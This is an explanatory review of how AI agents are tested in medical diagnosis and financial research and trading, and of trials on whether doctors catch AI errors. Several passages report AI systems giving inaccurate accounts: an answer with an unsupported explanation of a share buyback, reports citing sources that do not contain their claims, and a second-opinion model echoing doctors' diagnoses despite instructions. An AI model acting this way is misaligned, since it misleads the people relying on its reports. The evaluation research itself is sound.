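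When Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 disagreed, they found that o3 alone tended to stick with its first impression. The panel's Dr. Challenger role exists to counter this habit. But in *CDPR* (2026), a study of step-by-step diagnosis under cost limits, debate among several models improved accuracy less than training one small model for the job. Debate also raised the cost of testing, because every round tended to produce another request for confirmation. MAI-DxO probably avoids this increase because one of its roles is assigned to object to expensive tests.

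In *CDPR*, GPT-5.4 averaged 45.3% across the case collections. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), where agents work step by step through 10,000 cases of 19 conditions, the larger models reached 82–88%. The two tests are similar in kind and were published within months of each other, but their scores differ by about 40 points. Much of that gap must come from how many diseases the cases cover, how unusual they are, and how much the record reveals about the diagnosis. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of "85% accuracy" until it knows which patients the figure describes.

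### What the cases leave out

**Patients with nothing seriously wrong.** Each of the 304 journal cases involves a disease notable enough to publish, and every patient in MIRA's main test had one of the eight conditions. Real emergency departments also see many people with no serious illness. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms because their cases included no healthy patients.

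The omission matters a lot when the disease is rare. Suppose again that 1,000 people arrive with abdominal pain and ten have a blocked artery. Two agents each catch nine of the ten, so both score 90% on a test made up only of people with blocked arteries. The first agent also wrongly flags 1% of the other patients, which makes about 19 alarms in total, nearly half of them real. The second wrongly flags 10% of the others, which makes 108 alarms, 99 of them false. Each false alarm may lead to a scan, a bill and a frightened patient.

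"No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters, in the report that KSL carried. He was criticising multiple-choice exams, but the remark also applies to most simulated cases. The person who wrote the history already knew the diagnosis, and may have kept the details that turned out to matter and dropped the rest.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this could help. They prepared several versions of 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. One version contained roughly what the hospital knew on arrival: the complaint, vital signs and earlier illnesses. Another was a summary like those test-builders write with a language model, and a third was the history from the discharge notes. Four fairly small models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right 25.4% of the time from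 the arrival record, 39.7% from the summary and 45.3% from the discharge history.

Deleting the names of diseases did not narrow the gap. The helpful words were often descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. The patient may well have mentioned this on arrival, or a doctor may have written it down later because the bleeding had become obvious. The database has no bedside notes that could show which happened, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

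MIRA's simulated patient answers from the same kind of text. Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis early, but that check would not catch the subtler cues. Their stronger argument is that MIRA and the doctors questioned the same simulated patient, so any excess tidiness in its answers helped both. The audit lends this some support, since better text raised the scores of six interactive agents and barely changed their order. However, it didn't include doctors, who may be better or worse than a language model at picking up hints from wording. MIRA's lead over the doctors therefore looks fairly safe, but the 88.9% looks too high as a forecast for live patients.

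The audit found less fault with the gatekeeper, which could leak the diagnosis because it knows the answer and also makes up test results. Giving simulators the diagnosis made almost no difference to how strongly their laboratory results pointed to it. In exploratory work, however, Zhu and colleagues found hints that gatekeepers can raise the scores of agents that rely on such results. In Microsoft's own check, physicians read 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight, and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

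**Cases the model may have read.** Journal cases circulate widely, and a model trained on one could recall the answer instead of working it out. *AI Consilium* (2026), another study built on *New England Journal* cases, says it can't tell the two apart. Nori and colleagues have stronger evidence against recall. They held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished the design, most of these appeared after the models' training ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. But cases from 2024 and 2025 don't guard against recall in a model trained on text from 2026, so each new model needs to be tested on newer cases.

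MIMIC-IV is open only to registered researchers, which makes memorisation less likely for MIRA. But Ferber and colleagues cannot rule it out, because companies don't disclose their training data, and they suggest reading their scores as a possible upper limit. MIRA's cases, the hindsight audit and the 76 emergency records also all come from one Boston hospital, so an agent could do well on them because it suits that hospital's way of writing notes.

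**Consequences.** In a simulation, scan results come back at once and the patient does not deteriorate while the agent works. A needless biopsy adds a simulated cost but harms no one. MAI-DxO's price list accounts for some of this, but Nori and colleagues note that a practical agent would also have to weigh a test's risk and discomfort, the wait for its result, and whether the hospital can do it. The doctors in these studies also had no real patient at risk, and they had no colleagues to consult. It is hard to say whether that made them look worse or better than they are.

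Microsoft's next study should remove some of these doubts. Patients at Beth Israel will talk directly to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

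## Tests on analysts' tasks and in trading

Researchers test financial agents either by giving them questions that a junior analyst might get and marking the answers against an expert's, or by letting them trade and measuring their returns. The question tests resemble the tests on medical cases. Agents do fairly well on them but still often fail at longer calculations. Trading seems to be the stricter test, but an agent can make a profit for reasons other than good judgement. Once researchers account for those reasons, there is little evidence that a general-purpose agent can beat the market.

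### Questions about company filings

*Finance Agent* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, consists of 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year analyst in an investment bank. Every agent has two hours for each question and the same six tools: a search of the US regulator's database of company filings, a web search, a page downloader, a way to query downloaded pages, a calculator and a history of share prices.

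An easy question from the previous version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), asks how much Netflix's purchases of its own shares changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. The expert found two annual filings, added up three monthly figures from each, and got a fall of 79%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. The AI answer that Vals AI prints gives the same figures and adds that the fall was "driven largely by significantly higher share prices".

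The answer's own table doesn't support that explanation. Multiplying the shares by their prices gives spending of about $2.5 billion in the earlier quarter and $0.9 billion in the later one. Higher prices alone would have reduced the number of shares by about 42%, while the cut in spending alone would have reduced it by 64%. The answer leaves out the bigger cause, but every figure the question asked for is right, so a portfolio manager who checked only the figures would pass the mistake on.

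Version 2 has harder questions and stricter marking. Each question has a list of weighted checks, some of which are dealbreakers, meaning facts or figures without which the answer would be useless. A jury of three language models marks the answers. Suppose a question about the manufacturer that sold its warehouse had four equally weighted checks, and the dealbreaker was the adjusted profit of $80 million. An agent that found the $80 million but failed one of the other checks would get 75% on the main score, which gives partial credit, and zero under the all-pass rule, which requires passing every check. An agent that overlooked the warehouse sale would get the profit wrong and score zero on both, however good the rest of its answer was.

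On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4% in partial credit, averaging 16 minutes and $4.38 a question. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.6% at $0.77 a question. Vals AI gives the best all-pass score as 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another, so even the best agent gets something wrong or leaves something out in nearly half of its answers. The top score in May was almost the same, at 64.4%, but on an easier version. Claude Opus 4.7, which achieved it, scores only 51.5% on version 2, so the similar top scores don't mean that progress stopped. Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1 and no longer tests new models on version 2.

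The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the best score that any of the 81 models achieved in each category.

| Kind of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Comparing results with forecasts | 84.8% |
| Describing and comparing businesses | 83.4% |
| Finding figures and doing short calculations | 81.8% |
| Explaining share-price movements | 79.7% |
| Tracking changes in what a company discloses | 74.5% |
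| Adjusting reported profit for unusual items | 60.5% |
| Valuing a company by comparison with similar ones | 52.0% |
| Working out the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Building a financial model | 34.5% |

Agents are best at finding and summarising information, and worst at reconciling several documents or keeping numbers exact through many steps. The analysis of the manufacturer needed two of the agents' weaker skills, adjusting the profit and comparing the company with its peers. Vals AI describes two agents building a model of what a company's future cash is worth today. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns, and its figures were close but not accurate enough to earn the marks, because a small error early in such a model changes everything after it.

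The leaderboard has no human entry, so 65% can't be compared with what a junior analyst would score. Each question must also have a single correct answer, so Finance Agent can't test matters of judgement such as the manufacturer's restructuring charge.

### Whole reports and open-ended research

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase, 2026) compared AI-written investment reports with 100 reports from professional analysts at two firms. The reports covered 25 large American companies. The four AI tools came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity and ran on 2025 models such as o3, so newer models would probably do better. GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), after a small trial in which it agreed with human experts 80% of the time. Reports from one of the firms averaged 2.84, compared with 2.31 for the best AI tool. The AI reports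 tended to lack industry-specific measures and seldom tested what would happen if an assumption proved wrong.

The professionals also forecast company results better in most respects. Their average error on revenue was 10.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best AI tool, and their average error on operating profit was 5.3%, compared with 16.8%. They did far worse on free cash flow, the cash left after investment, which brought their overall average error close to that of the best tool. Depending on the tool, between 11% and 34% of the claims in the AI reports did not appear in the source they cited.

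The AI tools did better on share prices. Six months later, the price had reached the target in 40% of the professional firm's reports and in 44% to 57% of the AI reports. But Haque and colleagues generated the AI reports after the professional ones had come out, and in some cases after the company had announced its results. They told the tools to use nothing published after the date of the professional report, and found that nearly all the citations met this rule. A model could still have used later information that it read during the search or remembered from training, without citing it. The price targets are therefore weak evidence for the AI. The professionals' lead on revenue is more convincing, because any hindsight should have helped the AI tools there as well.

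Some questions in financial research have no agreed answer, even in hindsight. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave GPT-5.2 six questions that 164 human research teams had already answered from the same 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. The questions included whether clients' share of trading had changed over the years and whether the market had become more efficient. GPT-5.2 worked through the project 158 times. It received the same instructions as the human teams and a description of the data, and wrote code that the researchers ran on the confidential trades.

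The AI runs and the human teams nearly agreed on the clients' share of trading, with median estimates of a fall of 3.7% a year and 3.3% a year, respectively. The AI estimates varied much less. On harder questions, such as market efficiency, they usually still varied less but centred on a different figure from the teams' estimates. GPT-5.2 repeatedly made the same few choices. It usually fitted a straight line to the data, while people also averaged yearly changes. Many teams worked with daily figures, removed extreme values, or left out the opening and closing minutes of trading, but GPT-5.2 seldom did.

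Consistent results were not always accurate. A tenth of the AI runs estimated that the share of client trading done at the market price, a seemingly easy quantity to measure, grew by 120% a year or more. A share that more than doubles every year soon passes 100%, so these estimates are almost certainly wrong. People produced more extreme estimates on other questions, including a fall of more than six million percent a year. Menkveld (2026), in a post also called *AI "Errors"*, describes the absence of such extremes from the AI results as a "benevolent" error.

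The word "error" here means only a departure from what the human teams did, and Huang and colleagues don't say which side is right. O'Donovan (2026), in *AI "Errors": Discussion slides*, objects that without a known answer, the difference could be due to a failure by the AI, a failure by the people, or vague questions. He also points out that 158 runs of one model are more like one researcher on 158 different days than like 164 researchers, so some of the agreement was inevitable. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices, but the study did not include models from other companies.

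Such choices are hard for an investment firm to check because they are in the code and rarely appear in the written report. A reviewer would have to ask which days the agent left out, how it treated extreme values, and whether another reasonable method gives the same result.

### Four things that pass for skill

A backtest replays past market data to see what a trading method would have earned. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, identifies four ways an agent can do well in a backtest without choosing good investments. The agent may receive news before it was available, the model's training data may have covered the period, the whole market may have risen, or the run may have been lucky.

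Look-ahead bias is an error in a backtest caused by using information that was not yet available at the time of the simulated decision. The New York market closes at 16:00, and many companies publish their results shortly afterwards. Suppose the manufacturer's shares close at $50, good results come out at 16:05, and the shares open the next morning at $52. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date pairs the results with the $50 price. The simulated trader reads the results, buys at $50 and is 4% ahead by morning. A real trader who read the results and waited for the market to open would have paid $52.

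Wang measured this effect by applying a simple trading rule to headlines from 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets that the share will fall after a missed forecast or a lowered outlook. When Wang matched news by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. When Wang replayed each headline at the minute it came out and made each trade at the next opening, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points (0.067%) per trade.

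The difference comes from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. Matching by date let the rule trade on them before they were published, and those trades earned 103.0 basis points each, or about 18,300 in all. The rule's 444 trades together earned only 444 × 32.0, or about 14,200 basis points, so the other trades must have lost money overall, and all of the rule's apparent skill came from seeing the news early.

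As with published medical cases, a model may also have memorized the outcome in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

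*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* goes further, arguing that any analysis of historical data suffers from look-ahead bias because models have trained on all of it. Wang's results suggest that memory matters less in practice, at least for this kind of trading. Each agent traded some periods with company names and dates hidden, and others with the real names. With names, returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average, mainly because the agents held more shares, and there was no sign that they chose better ones. A model might still use what it remembers if asked a more direct question.

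### Separating alpha from exposure

Someone who buys an index fund earns the market's return without choosing anything. An agent that holds shares earns much of that return too, and it may also lean towards a style, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha is the part of an investment return that neither the market nor these common styles explain. Researchers estimate it with a factor regression, which finds the weights that best fit the agent's daily returns:

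agent's return − cash return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

Each factor is a return. The market factor is what shares earned above cash, the size factor is what small companies earned above the market, and so on. The weight on the market, b₁, is called beta. Suppose an agent keeps half its money in shares, so that its beta is 0.5, and favours no particular style. In a year when the market beats cash by 20%, the agent should beat cash by 10% even without skill. If it beats cash by 11%, its alpha is 1%.

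The choice of shares can also make an agent look better than it is. Wang's list contains 56 of today's largest American companies, so it leaves out companies that have since shrunk or failed. As a result, equal holdings of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index. Any agent trading from the list that year had this advantage regardless of its decisions.

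### Ninety-one runs of six models

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash and recovery (2020). Each agent starts with $100,000 and decides every fifth trading day, after reading prices, market indicators and headlines published before that day's close. It can hold up to ten shares, and its orders go through at the next opening price, with costs deducted.

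Wang also tested the benchmark itself for look-ahead bias. The test replays an agent's recorded answers in a market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, the benchmark has leaked future data. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the test caught them all when the chosen days were days the agent traded. When the days were chosen at fixed intervals, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

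Over the 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. The table gives average returns for three of the six models, from runs with names and dates hidden, and for three simple alternatives.

| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and recovery |
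|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal holdings of the 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

In 2022 every model lost less than the index fund because the agents kept more than half of their money in cash, so the result is not evidence of skill. Holding cash cost them money in 2026. In 2020 they timed their moves in and out of cash badly, with 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

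The agents' individual choices were no better than chance. Wang swapped the share in each decision for a random one from the same industry on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. The five models that regularly traded all preferred companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's return. When Wang took the headlines away from two of the models, they earned about as much as before, and they did no measurably worse when given headlines about the wrong company.

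Luck strongly affected the results of single runs. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed that sets details such as the disguised names, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. A ranking based on one run of each model would therefore be partly random.

These results come from small and mid-sized models, from Llama 3.2 3B up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of which was the strongest available. Each decision was a single call to the model, without tools or long memory, so the systems were much simpler than an agent that can open a filing and check a footnote. They traded only shares in large American companies, whose prices adjust quickly to news. The benchmark is good evidence against agents that read public headlines and trade once a week, but much weaker evidence about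 more capable ones.

### Correcting for the number of strategies tried

Someone who tries 100 trading strategies and reports only the best will usually have a good result, even if all 100 are worthless. An agent can invent and test that many before anyone looks at its work. The usual correction starts from the Sharpe ratio, which is higher when gains are steadier. It is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return, normally over a year.

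The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winning strategy with the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce. The formula for that bar is:

bar = s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of strategies tried, and s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If s is 0.5, the bar rises with N as follows.

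| Strategies tried | Sharpe ratio expected from the luckiest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 |

A second formula gives the confidence that the winner's true ratio is above the bar:

confidence = Φ[(SR − bar) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio and T is the number of returns. Skew describes how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis describes how often extreme ones occur. SR and the bar have to cover the same time period as each return, so if the returns are daily, annual ratios are divided by √252, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year.

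Suppose a strategy has an annual ratio of 1.8 over four years of normally distributed daily returns. If it was the only one anyone tried, the bar is zero and the confidence is above 99.9%. If it was the best of 100, the bar is 1.27 and the confidence falls to about 86%, short of the 95% that researchers usually want. The trading record is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't judge the strategy without knowing how many others its makers discarded.

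Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that logs every strategy an agent tests and applies this correction automatically. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 searched for strategies among 453 American shares and 39 funds, with up to 100 candidates in a search. None of their strategies passed all the tests, which included a check on later data not used in the search, but simply holding the market did. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had an implausible Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test, including the deflated Sharpe ratio. The correction accounts for luck in the search but can't detect look-ahead bias, so a backtest needs separate protection against each.

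### Published claims and live contests

Few published results have that protection. In November 2026, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) reviewed 18 well-known papers, most of them describing trading systems. The review looked for evidence on six points: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of shares, trading costs, the selection of the strategy, and results from more than one kind of market. No paper fully covered any of the first five. Four papers covered the sixth according to the review's text, but six did according to its detailed ratings.

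Some of these gaps appear in the examples above. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting based on which one earned the most during the test itself. FinCon's developers picked shares partly by how much news there was about them, including news from the test period. When another team reproduced TradingAgents on five shares over a year, costs cut its Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

Xu and colleagues selected the papers to illustrate different designs, so their counts can't be generalized to the whole field. They also rated what each paper reported, so a poorly documented backtest may still be sound. But it is reasonable to expect the seller of a trading agent to supply the missing evidence.

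A live contest removes look-ahead bias because the agent has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days with live prices and simulated trades. Agent Market Arena tested four agent designs with five models each on two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. DeepFund ran in March and April 2025, with a later extension. According to Xu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench and DeepFund left out trading fees, so an agent that made a profit in either might not make one in a real account.

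Contests also can't be repeated, so a model released next year can't trade the same 50 days, and nobody can rerun an earlier entrant to see whether it was lucky. Two runs of one model can end 5.2 points apart over most of a year, so the ranking in a short contest is weak evidence of which model is better. A contest is most useful as a check on a strategy that has already done well in a careful backtest.

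Even a real advantage might not last. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* points out that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which can erode the patterns an agent relies on. It proposes a different live test of how well a system can explain a share's movement around an earnings announcement using only what was known when the announcement came out. This measures understanding of the news more directly than trading profit does, though a system that can explain a price movement may not be able to profit from it.

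### Evidence in the agents' favour

The models could have a real alpha even though none was statistically significant. In a typical rta-bench-1 run, alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an advantage of about 14% a year would have been significant. A real gain of 3% a year would be valuable to a fund, but a single run would probably miss it, and confirming it could take decades of data. The average over all 91 runs is more precise and suggests that any gain shared by all six models is small, though an individual model could still have a larger gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index fund by 8 points in 2020, but Wang ran it only once in that form, and its training data covered the period.

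Language models seem to get some information from the news. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of each headline, and its ratings had a weak but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns, even with publication times respected. Ratings from a simple word list had no such relation. Trading on the model's ratings would have meant replacing 82% of the chosen shares every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain. Wang also cites earlier research in which GPT's ratings of headlines published after its training cutoff predicted returns, more strongly for small companies. Huang and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which AI beat human analysts at some return forecasts, particularly where knowledge of institutions mattered less.

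An audited record of real trading after costs would be more persuasive than any of this, but none of the 18 papers provides one. TiMi comes closest, since its developers report live trading and describe their fees and safeguards. However, Xu and colleagues could not obtain its cost records, and the TiMi paper does not reconcile its live results with its simulated ones. Wang notes that thousands of agents funded by their users already trade, so it should be possible to produce such a record.

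The clearest success in Wang's study was in following instructions. One added rule required GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when market conditions looked uncertain or bad. In all six comparisons, the agent then held less in shares, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The rule did not measurably improve returns. In a related test, three models had accounts that let them borrow to invest up to twice their money, but none of them borrowed.

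This suggests a more modest job for trading agents, in which people supply a strategy backed by evidence and the agent carries it out within limits. The six comparisons involved one model and nine shares and funds, too few to show how often an agent would break a rule. A fund that depends on a limit should build it into the trading account as well as the prompt, so that the software rejects any order that is too large, whatever the agent writes.

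## Experiments on whether people catch the AI's errors

Most plans for medical agents rely on a person to approve each draft, whereas a limit built into a trading account works even when no one is paying attention. Researchers have tested human approval by giving doctors AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. The doctors usually did better with the advice than without it. But in two experiments that measured how they handled wrong advice, they failed to correct it about two-thirds of the time.

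### CORA

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and shows its sources. It searches a library of guidelines and a textbook, rewriting the search for up to three rounds if the passages look insufficient, and then answers from the ten best.

The team recruited 46 physicians who worked in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the doctors first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The team did not mention in the invitation that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

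The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

Chanda and colleagues used two rates to separate good reliance from bad:

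- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to CORA's answer, and it came to 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer, and it came to 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

Ideally, a doctor would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. A doctor who accepted all of the AI's advice would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and one who ignored it all would score the reverse. These doctors clearly used some judgement, but they wrongly rejected the AI's advice about a third of the time and wrongly accepted it about as often.

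Whether doctors resisted wrong advice depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no cited passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did.

The doctors had good reason to trust citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors could not reliably tell whether it did. A doctor who finds the source relevant feels that she has checked the answer, even when the passage does not establish it.

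The same thing could happen with the manufacturer's annual report. If the agent gives the operating profit as $100 million and cites the income statement, the portfolio manager can open the filing and find $100 million on that page. The citation is genuine, but checking it doesn't lead the manager to the note about the warehouse near the back of the filing.

With only 25 and 23 cases, the two percentages have wide 95% intervals, from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded by it may have been more likely to call a passage supportive.

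The advice came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The team chose it because a clinic could keep patient data on its own computers and keep using the same version. A newer model would make fewer errors, but doctors might find the remaining errors harder to spot.

### Whether the doctors improved on CORA's answers

Emanuel and colleagues argued that a doctor who corrects a better-performing AI will tend to make the results worse. The CORA study's published counts are detailed enough to test this.

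| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistakes. Accepting every CORA answer would have given 87.5% accuracy, compared with the doctors' 82.6%.

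This supports Emanuel's argument, at least for exam-style questions. In a clinic, a doctor who disagrees with an agent can examine the patient again or order another test, but in this experiment doctors could only choose a multiple-choice answer. The count also gives all errors equal weight, though some are more serious than others.

For the design of human review, it matters that all 31 catches came from doctors who had the right answer before they saw CORA's, which the table doesn't show. In the 44 decisions where the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no doctor went on to find the right one.

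### Errors planted on purpose

CORA made its own mistakes, so the researchers could not control their number or severity. Other teams have written the mistakes themselves. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit every draft before sending it. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

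Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group chose to consult the model.

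That gap is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors lowered performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But some of the gap may have arisen because doctors who received wrong recommendations lacked the good advice the other group got, even if they ignored the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate this effect from that of being misled.

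The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product did not exist, and the study involved no language model. The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is also high, and radiologists might well have stopped trusting a real tool that was wrong so often.

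Some studies report much smaller rates, partly because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which adopting wrong AI advice harmed 12 of pathologists' 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so about one in ten of its errors caused this kind of harm. That is still far lower than the radiologists' rate, and it shows that automation bias need not be severe. A hospital comparing products should ask for the rate among the AI's errors, since a tool that is seldom wrong will have a low overall rate even if nobody checks it.

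Some evidence also suggests that clinicians filter out bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors and found 0.27 per draft in the AI-written replies that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in the comparison drafts. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but let subtler errors of clinical reasoning through.

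### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Early trials tested access to a chatbot without specifying how to use it. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases, and half the doctors could also use a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Many people took this to mean that doctors didn't know how to use the tool.

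A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of cases and scoring but changed how doctors worked with the AI. The 70 doctors used a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group wrote down their own answers first, pasted them in with the case, and got the AI's view as a second opinion. The software then set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

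Doctors scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second, and 75% with ordinary references. The difference between the two AI orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither order clearly improved on it.

When the AI went second, it raised the doctor's score on those parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. It was also less independent than a second opinion should be. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. The model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may mistake the agreement for confirmation. The software could avoid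 this by running the model without the doctor's answers and withholding its output until the doctor has finished.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial shows which order gives better scores but not which makes reviewers more alert to errors. One doctor noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when her temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. When the doctor pointed this out, the model immediately agreed.

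Official certification does not guarantee a gain in accuracy either. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that carries the EU's mark for medical use. Knitza and colleagues gave three difficult cases of rheumatic disease to 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Doctors with the tool got 33.3% right and took 94 seconds a case, while those using their normal methods got 35.0% right and took 206 seconds. The first group had got 22% right before using the tool, so the tool may have been about as useful as the usual references and much quicker. However, that group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above its accuracy.

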